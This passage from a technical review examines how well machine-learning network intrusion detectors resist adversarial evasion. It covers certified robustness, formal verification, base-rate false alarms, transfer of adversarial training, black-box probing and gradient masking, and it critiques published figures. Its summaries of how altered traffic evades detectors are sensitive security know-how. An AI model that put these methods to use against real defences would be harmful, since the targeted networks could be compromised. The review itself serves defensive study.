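BARS enlarged the certified region in every case, but some regions remained tiny. A radius of 0.0133 lets a field that runs from 0 to 1 move by little more than 1% of its range. Within one system, CADE, the radius for infiltration was 17 times the radius for the Hulk attack, so a single robustness figure for a detector could be misleading. Each field's radius is the furthest that field can move within the region, and moving all fields that far at once will generally take the input outside it.

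Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on records with BARS noise and tested it on altered FTP password-guessing traffic, where each field could change by up to 0.2. Retraining cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 40%. It cut the rate for another method, which uses a neural network to generate the changes, only from 100% to 85%, so the detector still missed most of the traffic altered that way. These successes do not contradict the certificates, because changes that large can fall outside the certified regions.

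Researchers have since tried to certify more kinds of change. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) describes a way to enlarge the certified region further. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues consider padding and delays together with inserted dummy packets, so the number of packets can change as well as their properties. These changes are closer to what an intruder can do than small shifts in every field, but each certificate still covers only a limited set of changes.

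### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling. A complete verifier either finds an input that breaks a stated rule or proves that the rule holds for every input it covers. Many neural networks are made of linear pieces, so the verifier can divide the problem into cases that resemble the two-field example. The number of cases makes this difficult. If a rule allows each of ten packets to travel in either direction, the directions alone create 1,024 combinations.

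*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) reports work on verifying small intrusion detectors. The verifier took roughly eight minutes to check all the rules on a network with about 44,000 parameters. Checking one of those rules took 41 seconds on a network of that size and almost five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million parameters.

Flood compared two kinds of guarantee on denial-of-service attacks. The first was local, like the guarantee around the record (0.6, 0.4). Flood used adversarial training with ε = 0.1 and verified that the model was robust around each input point. On attacks and benign traffic from another dataset, the model's F1 was only 0.58, close to the 0.56 of a model with ordinary training. The proof was valid, but it covered only small changes to the old records, which did not resemble the traffic in the new dataset.

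The other guarantee used global rules, which apply throughout a region of possible inputs. One rule requires the model to classify a flow as malicious if it opens a normal TCP connection but then has unusually long gaps between packets. Flood generated extra training records that met the rules' conditions but that the model misclassified, then verified the finished model. The model's F1 was 0.91 on the other public dataset and 0.95 on traffic that Flood had generated with different network speeds and web page sizes. Flood wrote the rules with such variation in mind, so they may help less when traffic changes in unanticipated ways.

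The guarantee from a verified rule also depends on how the rule is worded. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of correction because the verifier kept finding exceptions, including records that no real traffic could produce. The final verified rules for denial-of-service attacks covered 83% of the malicious records in the test data. The rules for benign traffic covered only 2% of the benign records, so the proof placed no limit on false alarms for the other 98%.

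Flood also applied BARS to the model with verified global rules. BARS gave radii greater than 1 for fields limited to values from 0 to 1, because most of the noise it added pushed those fields below zero, where no record is valid. A large certified radius can therefore be very weak evidence of robustness on real traffic.

### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.001 raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

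This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied to the field in 2000. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alert, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about 66% of alerts would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson assumed the intrusion numbers because he had little data on real incidents, but the result would be similar for any network where attacks are a tiny share of events.

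Now suppose a defence against evasion doubles the false alarm rate and leaves the detection rate for ordinary attacks unchanged.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| True alerts per day | 99 | 99 |
| False alerts per day | About 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.98% | 0.49% |

The defence might still be useful if intruders are evading the detector. If they alter all 100 malicious flows, and the defence increases the detection rate for those flows from 0.60 to 0.99, it catches 39 more malicious flows a day. It also produces 10,000 more false alerts a day, or about 256 for each additional malicious flow caught. If an analyst spends one minute on each alert, checking the extra false alerts takes about 167 hours a day. Grouping related alerts would reduce this work.

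Some defences raise the false alarm rate by design. In the two-field example, lowering the alert threshold from 1 to 0.8 would catch the altered record, but every benign record scoring between 0.8 and 1 would also trigger an alert. Axelsson (1999) makes an earlier version of the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointing out that relaxing the definition of an intrusion raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

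A defence can avoid the trade-off if it also improves the model. Retraining CADE with BARS noise lowered its false alarm rate on benign traffic from 4.95% to 2.83%, with no increase in missed detections. However, even the lower rate would produce about 283,000 false alerts a day on the network with 10 million flows, which would leave the improved model far from usable.

### Why partial robustness is still possible

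These theorems restrict universal claims, such as the claim that one model withstands every kind of change or works on every network. They don't rule out the partial robustness that a defender may need, such as protecting one network against a known range of changes at a false alarm rate that its analysts can handle. Several of the experiments showed worthwhile gains of this kind.

Limits on what an intruder can do may also help the defender. A theorem that lets every feature change independently allows attacks that may be impossible in real traffic. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned such limits from network and phishing data as rules that records must obey. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples made by standard methods broke those rules, and enforcing the rules raised model accuracy under attack by up to 34%. The attacker in these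 tests had full knowledge of the model, so the gain did not depend on keeping the model secret.

That result contrasts with the group's 2020 study, in which most altered records obeyed learned rules and still evaded detection. The two studies used different methods, and the "up to" figure in the later one is its best case. Traffic rules can make evasion harder, but how much harder depends on which rules the defender enforces and how much freedom they leave the intruder.

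## Tests against attack methods a defence was not trained on

Adversarial training prepares a detector for particular alteration methods, such as FGSM or PGD, but an intruder may use a different one. The protection should carry over to the new method if the detector has learned something general about altered attacks, but probably won't if it has only learned the traces that FGSM leaves in a record. A direct test would train the defence on all but one of several methods and measure how often the remaining method succeeds.

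The method used to disguise an attack, such as FGSM, is separate from the attack's family, such as port scanning or denial of service, and either can be new to a detector. A detector that recognises a familiar attack in a new disguise can still miss a family it was not trained on.

### Eight methods, all present in training

Alatawi's study uses eight alteration methods and at first appears to test whether a defence carries over to attack methods it was not trained on. Alatawi took about 6.3 million records, 82% of them benign, from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several public datasets into one flow format and covers twenty categories of attack. A fifth of the records were kept for testing. Alatawi then used a surrogate model to generate 820,903 adversarial examples for training and 205,224 for testing.

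The first defence was an ensemble of the nine models that did best on unaltered traffic, trained without altered records. The average attack success rate was 60% with a majority vote, 55% with averaged scores and 52% with a second-level model. Success varied widely between attack methods. PGD succeeded 98% of the time and FGSM 95%, but JSMA only 13%, and the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the largest change to any field (CW∞) only 9%. JSMA and CW∞ also had the lowest median success rates against single undefended models, so the ensembles may have contributed little to these low rates.

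Adversarial training worked well against PGD and FGSM, but CW∞ still succeeded 39% of the time and ZOO 44%. The combined defence, an adversarially trained ensemble, failed only against ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time.

All eight methods supplied examples for both training and testing, so none of these results concerns an unseen method. The 39% and 44% results show that adversarial training can leave large gaps even under favourable conditions, when the models have trained on the attack method. They don't show what would happen with a method left out of training.

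Alatawi's defended models learned three classes (normal, attack and adversarial), so they could succeed by recognising the traces of an alteration method without recognising the attack underneath. Some of those traces may be absent from real traffic. The same researcher's earlier doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (2024, under the spelling Alatwi), tested eleven generic attack methods on two other datasets. These methods put fractions into yes-or-no fields and assigned one record to several protocols at once. A model that learns to spot such errors could do well against any method that makes them, yet be no better at detecting an intruder who sends valid traffic.

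The three classes may also help explain why ZOO evaded the defended detector even though Alatawi's second model identified its examples so well. The second model only had to distinguish those examples from other altered records, whereas the defended detector had to distinguish them from normal traffic, which would be harder if ZOO makes few visible changes. Alatawi did not test this explanation.

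The study also gives two figures for the attacks' average success rate against undefended models: 41% in the abstract and conclusion, and 56% in the section on defences. No table lists the rate, but it can be calculated from the tables. The test set had 230,879 ordinary attack records and 205,224 altered ones. On average, the undefended models detected 87% of the ordinary records and 67% of all records combined, so they must have missed about 56% of the altered ones. If they had missed 41%, the combined detection rate would have been about 74%. The thesis also gives 41%, so the figure in the abstract may be left over from the earlier version. Starting from 56% makes the fall to 3% under the combined defence larger than the abstract claims, but the fall was still measured against familiar attack methods.

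### Leaving a method out

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial images that was trained on one attack method at a time and tested on seven others, a design that Alatawi's study lacks. After training on FGSM, the detector's average accuracy on other gradient-based methods was 99.8%. On TIPIM, a different kind of method, its F1 averaged over the classes was only 84%. Most of the eight methods were close variants of FGSM, so detection probably carried over easily between them. Images also lack the dependencies between fields that traffic records have, so the percentages may not apply to network traffic.

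In intrusion detection, Olukola and Rahimi built their AMDS system around the differences between alteration methods. Which of its three warning signals worked best depended on the method. Disagreement among its six models worked best for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and for SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs. They also used two cruder methods, Injection and Morphing. Injection adds random noise to every field, and uncertainty in the combined prediction detected it best. Morphing shifts every field by a fixed fraction of its standard deviation, and distance from normal traffic detected it best.

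AMDS weights its signals using examples from six attack methods. Its tests covered the same six methods and a second version of PGD, which limits the total size of the change to the input. Against this second version, AMDS was 79.4% accurate, while a plain vote among its models was 82.6% accurate.

Even the second version of PGD may not have been new to the system. The paper describes learning from six methods, but it reports an average AUC of 0.702 for the gradient-based category. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive record, here an altered one, higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reported 0.702 matches the average over five gradient-based methods, including the second version of PGD. Without that version, the average would be 0.752.

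AMDS improved accuracy most against Injection, from 54.5% with the plain vote to 83.8%. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 55.2% against Morphing, but average accuracy against the gradient-based methods fell from 92.5% to 91.0%. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that the system needs examples of likely attacks in advance and that its performance on unseen attack families is an open question.

AMDS's AUC figures are also hard to reconcile with its alerts. The AUC for FGSM examples was 0.943, but another table in the paper shows that AMDS flagged only 2.4% of them as adversarial. At a 10% false positive rate, a detector with that AUC should have caught far more.

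One of the models compared with AMDS was the same six-model ensemble, retrained on PGD examples alone and then tested on all seven attack methods. This comes closer to testing whether a defence works against methods it was not trained on.

| Alteration method | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, ensemble trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each field | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| PGD, limit on total change | 82.6% | 84.1% |
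| FGSM | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| SPSA | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| Injection | 54.5% | 53.4% |
| Morphing | 49.1% | 48.9% |

Training on PGD helped slightly against the two versions of PGD and not at all against the other attack methods. This is direct evidence that protection carries over poorly, but it is weak. The training improved accuracy against PGD itself by only 0.6 percentage points, so there was little protection to carry over.

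The size of the changes could also explain the failures against Injection and Morphing. Training allowed each field to move by up to 0.02 standard deviations, whereas Morphing moves every field by 0.05 and Injection typically adds noise of about the same size. The models sorted traffic into seven classes, so some errors may have confused one attack with another, which would still raise an alert.

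### When unrealistic training examples help

The strongest evidence that protection carries over from one attack method to another comes from botnet detection. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on examples that no real traffic could produce can protect it against realistic ones. Unrealistic examples are appealing because they are faster to generate. PGD took 0.12 seconds to produce a botnet example, while FENCE, which updates related fields together, took 0.95 seconds. In a check against a set of traffic rules, all of FENCE's examples passed and none of PGD's did.

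They used three botnets from CTU-13, a public collection of recorded botnet traffic, with separate recordings for training and testing. For each botnet, they trained one neural network normally, one on PGD examples and one on FENCE examples. The attack method could take five steps to alter a record during training, while FENCE could take 100 in the tests. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of FENCE's examples that the model still classified as malicious.

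| Botnet | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, PGD training | AUC, FENCE training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD or FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0% | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.596 | 85% | 100% |
| Virut | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.719 | 71% | 100% |

PGD training gave complete protection against FENCE in all three cases and reduced AUC less than training on FENCE itself did. The paper's text gives slightly lower protection figures in places, including 96% and 99.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

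The same approach worked less well for text classifiers and malware detectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained text classifiers on sentences with altered characters and tested them on sentences with words replaced by synonyms. They trained malware detectors on altered feature records and tested them on working program files modified by an attack called AIMED. One of their methods for altering malware records satisfied every feature rule they checked, yet training on its examples lowered robust accuracy from 76.3% to 75.8%. Satisfying such rules is therefore not enough to make a training example useful.

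They explain these differences partly by direction and size. If a and b are the changes that two methods make to the same record, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when both changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare sizes, the researchers divided the distance a method moved a record by the distance from the original record to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. The last column of the next table compares the gain in robust accuracy from unrealistic examples with the gain from realistic ones.

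| Case | Cosine similarity | Relative size, unrealistic method | Relative size, realistic method | Share of the realistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

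The malware result fits this account well, since AIMED's changes were vastly larger than PGD's and in a different direction. The text results fit less well. For the film reviews, the cosine similarity was about the same as for Neris and the two methods' changes were much closer in size, but less than a third of the gain carried over. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive, although FENCE moved Neris and Virut records about four times as far as PGD did.

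The fields that each method changed may matter more. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. A model that learned not to rely on that number would be harder to fool with either method. In the text experiments, by contrast, the synonym examples spanned a wider range of the model's internal representations than the misspelled ones, so training on misspellings left part of that range uncovered.

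Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the text training from 5 passes through the data to 20, and the number of altered malware records from 1,500 to 6,000. Neither increase closed the gap to realistic training.

The training procedures also differed between the two domains. The botnet models trained on fresh PGD examples throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest, retrained once on examples that, in PGD's case, came from a separate neural network. Some of the difference between the botnet and malware results may therefore come from the training procedure and the type of model.

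The botnet result covers only one realistic attack, and both FENCE and PGD follow the model's gradient, so it doesn't show that PGD training would help against a method like ZOO. The Rbot model was poor even on unaltered traffic, with an AUC of 0.635, which makes its perfect robust accuracy less useful. The Virut result may rest on only about 37 botnet records, if the 0.74% botnet share given in the paper applies to its roughly 5,000 test records.

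AUC also does not measure the false alarm rate at the detector's threshold. If PGD training raised the scores of all records equally, the AUC would stay the same, but at the same threshold the model would flag more altered attacks and more benign traffic. The nearly unchanged AUC for Neris is a good sign, but PGD training may still have increased false alarms.

### Leaving out whole families of attack

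Labelled examples of new attacks are scarce, so some researchers have used altered versions of known attacks instead. Zaro (2026) planned to do this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, and included some unfamiliar attack families only as a check. The detectors coped with the altered attacks but missed most of the unfamiliar ones, and this mismatch became the subject of the study. None of the detectors had a defence against evasion, so the study provides only indirect evidence about such defences.

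Zaro used a corrected version of CICIDS-2017 and four models: a random forest, XGBoost (another tree-based model) and two neural networks. In one test, Zaro trained the models on six attack families and tested them on altered records from those families. The alterations could change 42 of the 82 fields and, at the largest size in this comparison, roughly double a typical field. In the other test, Zaro removed one family from training and measured how many of its unaltered records the model detected. Every threshold allowed about 1% false alarms, and Zaro repeated the tests with five random samples of the data.

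| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, most damaging alteration | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Denial of service left out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service left out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning left out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing left out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
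| Average over six left-out families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to alterations, but the random forest detected almost twice the share of the unfamiliar families. A robustness score would not have helped a defender choose between them. All four models recognised distributed denial of service, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service traffic, which looks similar.

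Results for a single family could depend heavily on the sample. The random forest detected more than 80% of the port scans with two of the samples and less than 26% with the other three. The averages also include two families with few test records, botnets (221) and web attacks (32), but leaving them out did not remove the gap for any model. The gap also appeared on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where Zaro tested three of the models. The detection rate there was lower for left-out families than for altered attacks by 16.5 percentage points for the random forest, 28.1 points for XGBoost and 67.9 points for the convolutional network.

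Distance from known attacks explains most of the gap. An altered port scan can move only as far from the original as the perturbation set allows, so it usually stays near records the model has learned to recognise. A new attack family can lie anywhere in the feature space, including among records the model classifies as benign. Adversarial training enlarges the recognised region around known attacks, so there is little reason to expect it to cover a distant family. However, Zaro did not test whether adversarial training would narrow the gap.

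A smaller test in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) had an even worse result. Models trained on CICIDS-2017 without infiltration and botnet traffic detected none of the 159 records from those families, but their weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test records were benign. One model had an AUC of 0.755, so it tended to score the missed attacks higher than benign traffic, but still too low to raise an alert.

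Zaro's random forest, by contrast, detected 94% of botnet records after training without any. The two studies used different thresholds and different versions of the data, and the smaller study left out two families at once. Both had so few botnet records that neither figure is a reliable estimate for botnets in general.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic, so every attack family and alteration method is new to it. Zaro's results for two such detectors were discouraging, even though this design seems to avoid the problem of carrying a defence over from known attacks to new ones. An autoencoder detected 4.6% of attack records on average, and an isolation forest, which looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, detected 10.5%. Their AUCs were 0.90 and 0.88, but they missed most attacks because normal traffic contains many odd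 but harmless flows, and most attacks were less unusual than the strangest 1% of normal flows.

*NIDS-Vis* (He, Kim and Asghar, 2024) studied how easily small changes can fool neural-network anomaly detectors. Its algorithm uses only the detector's outputs to trace the boundary between normal and suspicious traffic near chosen records. This makes the assessment of robustness less dependent on any one alteration method. If the boundary lies very close to an attack record, many different methods could probably push the record across it.

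The thesis *Adversarial Attacks, Defences and Visualisation for AI-based NIDS*, which includes work by He and colleagues, reports that detectors with more complex boundaries were more accurate but easier to fool. This is probably because a boundary with many folds can follow normal traffic closely but leaves small benign regions near attacks. He and colleagues propose two remedies, dividing the feature space into parts and changing the loss function used in training. Both are meant to improve the boundary itself, so they could also help against attack methods that nobody simulated.

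### Conditions for carry-over

A defence is most likely to work against a new attack method when that method exploits the same weakness as the one used in training. PGD training worked against FENCE on Neris because both methods relied heavily on one field and pushed records in nearly the same direction. The image detector recognised unfamiliar variants of FGSM for a similar reason. The text experiments show that a similar direction is not enough, because the new method may also reach records far from any training example.

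Before an attack, a defender can check whether two methods change different fields, or whether one makes much larger changes than the other. If either is true, training on the first method gives little reason for confidence against the second. Adding the second method to training may help, but Alatawi's results for ZOO show that it may not be enough, and the theory of multiple perturbation types gives reason to expect trade-offs. Protection against altered versions of known attacks is also weak evidence of protection against new attack families, at least for the undefended models that Zaro tested.

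Computing time is not a good reason to skip the direct test. With eight alteration methods, leaving out each in turn takes eight training runs per model. Zaro's main experiment left out each of six families in turn for four models, repeated everything five times, and took 76 minutes on one graphics processor.

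## Tests against attackers who cannot see the model or who adapt to it

A defence that withstands a white-box test may still fail against a black-box attacker, even though a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more. The test shows only what one search method found within one perturbation set. A fully informed attacker could often find evasions that the test missed, and sometimes an attacker who cannot see the model can too.

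Suppose 30 of 100 malicious flows could each evade a detector with some change within the perturbation set. A perfect white-box attacker would succeed with all 30. A tester who runs PGD might find working changes for only 5, while a black-box attacker who tries many variants might find them for 20. Neither can exceed 30, but the black-box attacker can exceed the tester's total.

The kind of change an attacker makes to the traffic can also matter more than knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes a test in which Apruzzese and colleagues added random amounts to the duration, bytes and packets of botnet flows, without using the models' gradients. Three types of detector had caught 93% to 97% of the original flows but caught only 31% to 34% of the altered ones. Adversarial retraining raised the detection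 rate to between 49% and 60%, and removing the three fields raised it to between 76% and 89%.

A defence may also be tuned to particular attack algorithms. In another study that Alatwi and Morisset review, adversarial training helped a neural network against standard methods such as PGD but not against FlowMerge, which blends a malicious flow with a typical flow from the class the attacker wants to imitate. FlowMerge was designed for a fully informed attacker, so even among white-box tests, good results against one attack did not predict good results against another.

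Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks if the white-box result is a true upper limit on the attacker's success, and if the black-box attacker faces the same complete system and is limited to the same set of changes. A certificate or a complete verification can provide such a limit, but a search with several strong attack methods can only approximate it.

### Hidden gradients

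The detector described earlier raises an alert when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. If its designer changes the output from a score to 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert, a tiny change to either field almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, and their success rate drops to zero.

The new output disables the test but does not make the detector harder to evade. Moving the record from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4) still turns the alert off, and an attacker could find that change by trying variants or by using a surrogate model whose gradient is intact.

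*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks designed to get around the hiding broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper also listed warning signs of hidden gradients, one of which is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. When published results show this pattern, a weak white-box test is a likely explanation.

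Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they selected from major conferences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so the researchers tailored an attack to each defence. This result is not a failure rate for intrusion detection, because the defences were mainly for image classifiers and the researchers chose them to illustrate a range of approaches.

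Intrusion detection researchers now acknowledge the problem, but adaptive tests are still not routine. In their 2024 survey, Ennaji and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as only partially addressed and urge researchers to test against them. Researchers rarely hide gradients deliberately, partly because they know that adaptive attacks can defeat this defence, but gradient hiding can still arise as a side effect, as it did with the activation function in elShehaby and Matrawy's small network.

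### How researchers test defences

Alatwi and Morisset searched five databases in September 2021 and found 61 relevant studies. About 44% proposed new ways to make adversarial examples, while only 26% concerned defences. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector in 60% of the studies. They concluded that researchers had tested most defences on white-box attacks. Of the sixteen defence studies in their table, thirteen are labelled white-box, one grey-box and two black-box.

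Some of those labels are questionable. One of the thirteen studies generated its adversarial examples on a neural network and transferred them to other kinds of model, which is usually a black-box test. Two others used only FGSM, which is a weak white-box test because it takes a single step. The imbalance is still clear, but not all thirteen studies tested against the strongest possible attacker.

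Black-box tests tend to give the attacker too much feedback, just as white-box tests tend to give too much knowledge of the model. The 2024 survey by Ennaji and colleagues notes that several black-box studies let the attacker query the detector freely and see its verdicts, which is unlikely on a working network.

### Voting, retraining and query detection

One of the two black-box defence studies in that table introduced TIKI-TAKA, a framework that combines five attack methods with three defences. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras describe it more fully in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. They trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked them using 50,000 malicious flows. The attacker learned only whether the network classified each attempt as benign or malicious, and could change 22 fields, many of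 them timings, by up to 20% each.

Without a defence, the highest success rate was 35.7%. Success could vary widely with the attack method. Against one network, Pointwise, which resets altered fields one by one, succeeded 35.2% of the time. NES, which estimates the gradient from the detector's responses, succeeded only 6.3% of the time. A tester who used only NES would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

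The simplest of the three defences was a vote that passed a flow as benign only if all three networks classified it as benign. The Boundary attack, which moves along the edge between benign and malicious verdicts, succeeded 20.1% of the time against the most robust single network but 8.0% against the vote. The vote probably gave some real protection, because this attack does not follow a gradient. Zhang and colleagues also see an advantage in the vote having no gradient for methods such as NES to estimate, but that alone would be poor evidence of robustness.

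They also retrained the networks once on about 3.5 million examples made with FGSM and two related white-box methods. These methods could change any field by up to 20%, a range that includes every change the black-box attacker could make. The last defence, query detection, looked for the many similar flows that an attacker sends while searching for a change that evades detection.

The table gives success rates averaged over the five methods and four targets (the three networks and their vote), calculated from the paper's charts. The networks either only classified traffic as benign or malicious, or also identified fourteen types of attack.

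| Defence added | Two classes | Fifteen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial retraining | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| Retraining and query detection | 4.7% | 4.9% |

The paper's text gives the average attack success rate after retraining as 5.78% with two classes and 6.70% with fifteen. According to the charts, those figures are the reductions in percentage points, so the remaining rates were about two to three times as high as stated.

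Retraining on white-box examples thus gave some protection against black-box attacks, which contradicts Alatwi and Morisset's statement that it helps only against white-box attacks. But the protection was modest, even though the attacker stayed within the range of changes used in training. In one case, retraining raised NES's success rate from 6.3% to 18.8% against the network that had resisted NES best before retraining.

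The study also shows that reusing old examples in a test can make a defence look almost twice as effective as it is against new ones. After retraining with two classes, the simplest network blocked 60% of the black-box examples that had fooled it before. But when the attacks ran again on the retrained network, their average success rate fell by only about a third.

Query detection helped much more. For each sending address, the system keeps the last 500 flows and reduces each to three numbers, so that similar flows lie close together. If a new flow is very close, on average, to its 200 nearest neighbours, the system can block the address. Four of the five attack methods set off the detector on their 201st query, as soon as there were 200 earlier flows to compare, and the fifth did so by about the 208th.

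Most of the attacks that still got through needed only one query, because the networks had already misclassified the original flow. Nearly all of these were infiltration traffic. Zhang and colleagues had removed a timing field that proved essential for recognising it, and detection of infiltration rose above 97% when they restored the field. Much of the remaining 4.7% was therefore ordinary detection failure, and the defences stopped most of the evasion in this test.

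However, none of the five methods was designed to evade query detection. An attacker who needs fewer than 200 queries would not trigger detection, and one who controls many machines could split the queries among their addresses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might mix in dissimilar traffic, and they chose a larger store of flows to allow for this, but they report no results for such an attacker.

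The number of false alarms these defences would raise is also uncertain. Query detection raised no false alarms on simulated traffic, but that traffic came from the training data. Judging by the precision and recall figures, retraining raised the vote's false alarm rate from about 0.7% to 1.1%. On a network with 10 million benign flows a day, that would mean roughly 40,000 extra false alerts daily.

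### Probing without verdicts

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, studied an attacker who cannot see the detector's verdicts. Their simulated attacker made slight changes to traffic and inferred which fields mattered from indirect signs of the detector's workload, such as response time. The attack reduced the accuracy of a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it detected from 97% to 44%. An additional anomaly detector caught only 16% of the altered traffic.

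The random forest had no defence against evasion, so its losses are only indirect evidence of how defences fail. The additional detector's failure is more direct evidence, but it was a general-purpose anomaly detector, not one built for this attack. The indirect signs included processor and memory use, which an outsider usually cannot see. The attacker therefore needed less information about the model than a white-box attacker, but possibly more access to the machine running it.

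### Adaptive Feature Poisoning

In December 2025 the same three researchers proposed a defence against this kind of probing, Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP). Ennaji and colleagues argue that most earlier defences suit particular attack methods, require access to the model's internals or stay fixed while attackers change. They say, for instance, that MANDA could become less effective if attackers changed how they alter records, and that another defence had been tested only against attackers whose surrogate model resembled the target. They also criticise the field for testing defences on only one model or against only one type of attack.

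AFP tries to make the detector's behaviour misleading to anyone who is studying it. It first records normal values for traffic fields, such as duration and bytes per second, and for signs of workload, such as response time. It then watches for a sudden shift in the workload. When it finds one, it checks which traffic fields have moved furthest from normal, on the assumption that the attacker is probing those fields, and adds random noise to them before the model receives the record:

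x′ᵢ = xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn evenly from −εᵢ to εᵢ

εᵢ = ε_base + α dᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of field i, dᵢ measures how far the field has moved from normal, ε_base is the minimum noise and α sets how much the noise increases with dᵢ. If ε_base is 0.01, α is 0.05 and dᵢ is 2, then εᵢ is 0.11, and a duration of 0.30 could reach the model as anything from 0.19 to 0.41. An attacker who repeats the same probe may see different responses.

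The paper's account of AFP is not fully consistent. The algorithm adds a little noise to every field at all times, but the results section says AFP left more than 99.99% of flows untouched. The paper also says in one place that AFP targets sensitive fields, and in another that it alters only fields with no direct effect on the verdict. If the noise cannot affect the verdict, it is unclear how it would mislead an attacker trying to learn from the verdicts.

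Ennaji and colleagues tested AFP on a random forest with 1,314,720 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including 143,849 attacks. In one test, AFP activated for only 100 flows, and the detector was 99.25% accurate and detected 97% of attacks. These figures are the same as for the undefended detector on unaltered traffic, although the paper presents them as strong resilience. Changing 100 flows out of 1.3 million could hardly have affected them.

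The more informative tests compared the detector under three kinds of attack, with and without AFP.

| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Attacks detected without AFP | Attacks detected with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

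The share of attacks detected fell with AFP in every case, although a defence against evasion is meant to prevent missed attacks. Accuracy rose in every case, and the paper treats this as evidence that AFP works. Under silent probing, the random forest caught about 26,000 attack flows without AFP and about 4,300 with it. Its accuracy improved only because false alarms fell from more than 75,000 to roughly 4,000.

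With AFP, the random forest's accuracy was 89.1%, or 89.06% before rounding. Benign flows made up exactly that share of the test set, so a detector that never raised an alert would have scored the same. The paper warns that always-on versions of AFP risk classifying every attack as benign, and something close to that seems to have happened here.

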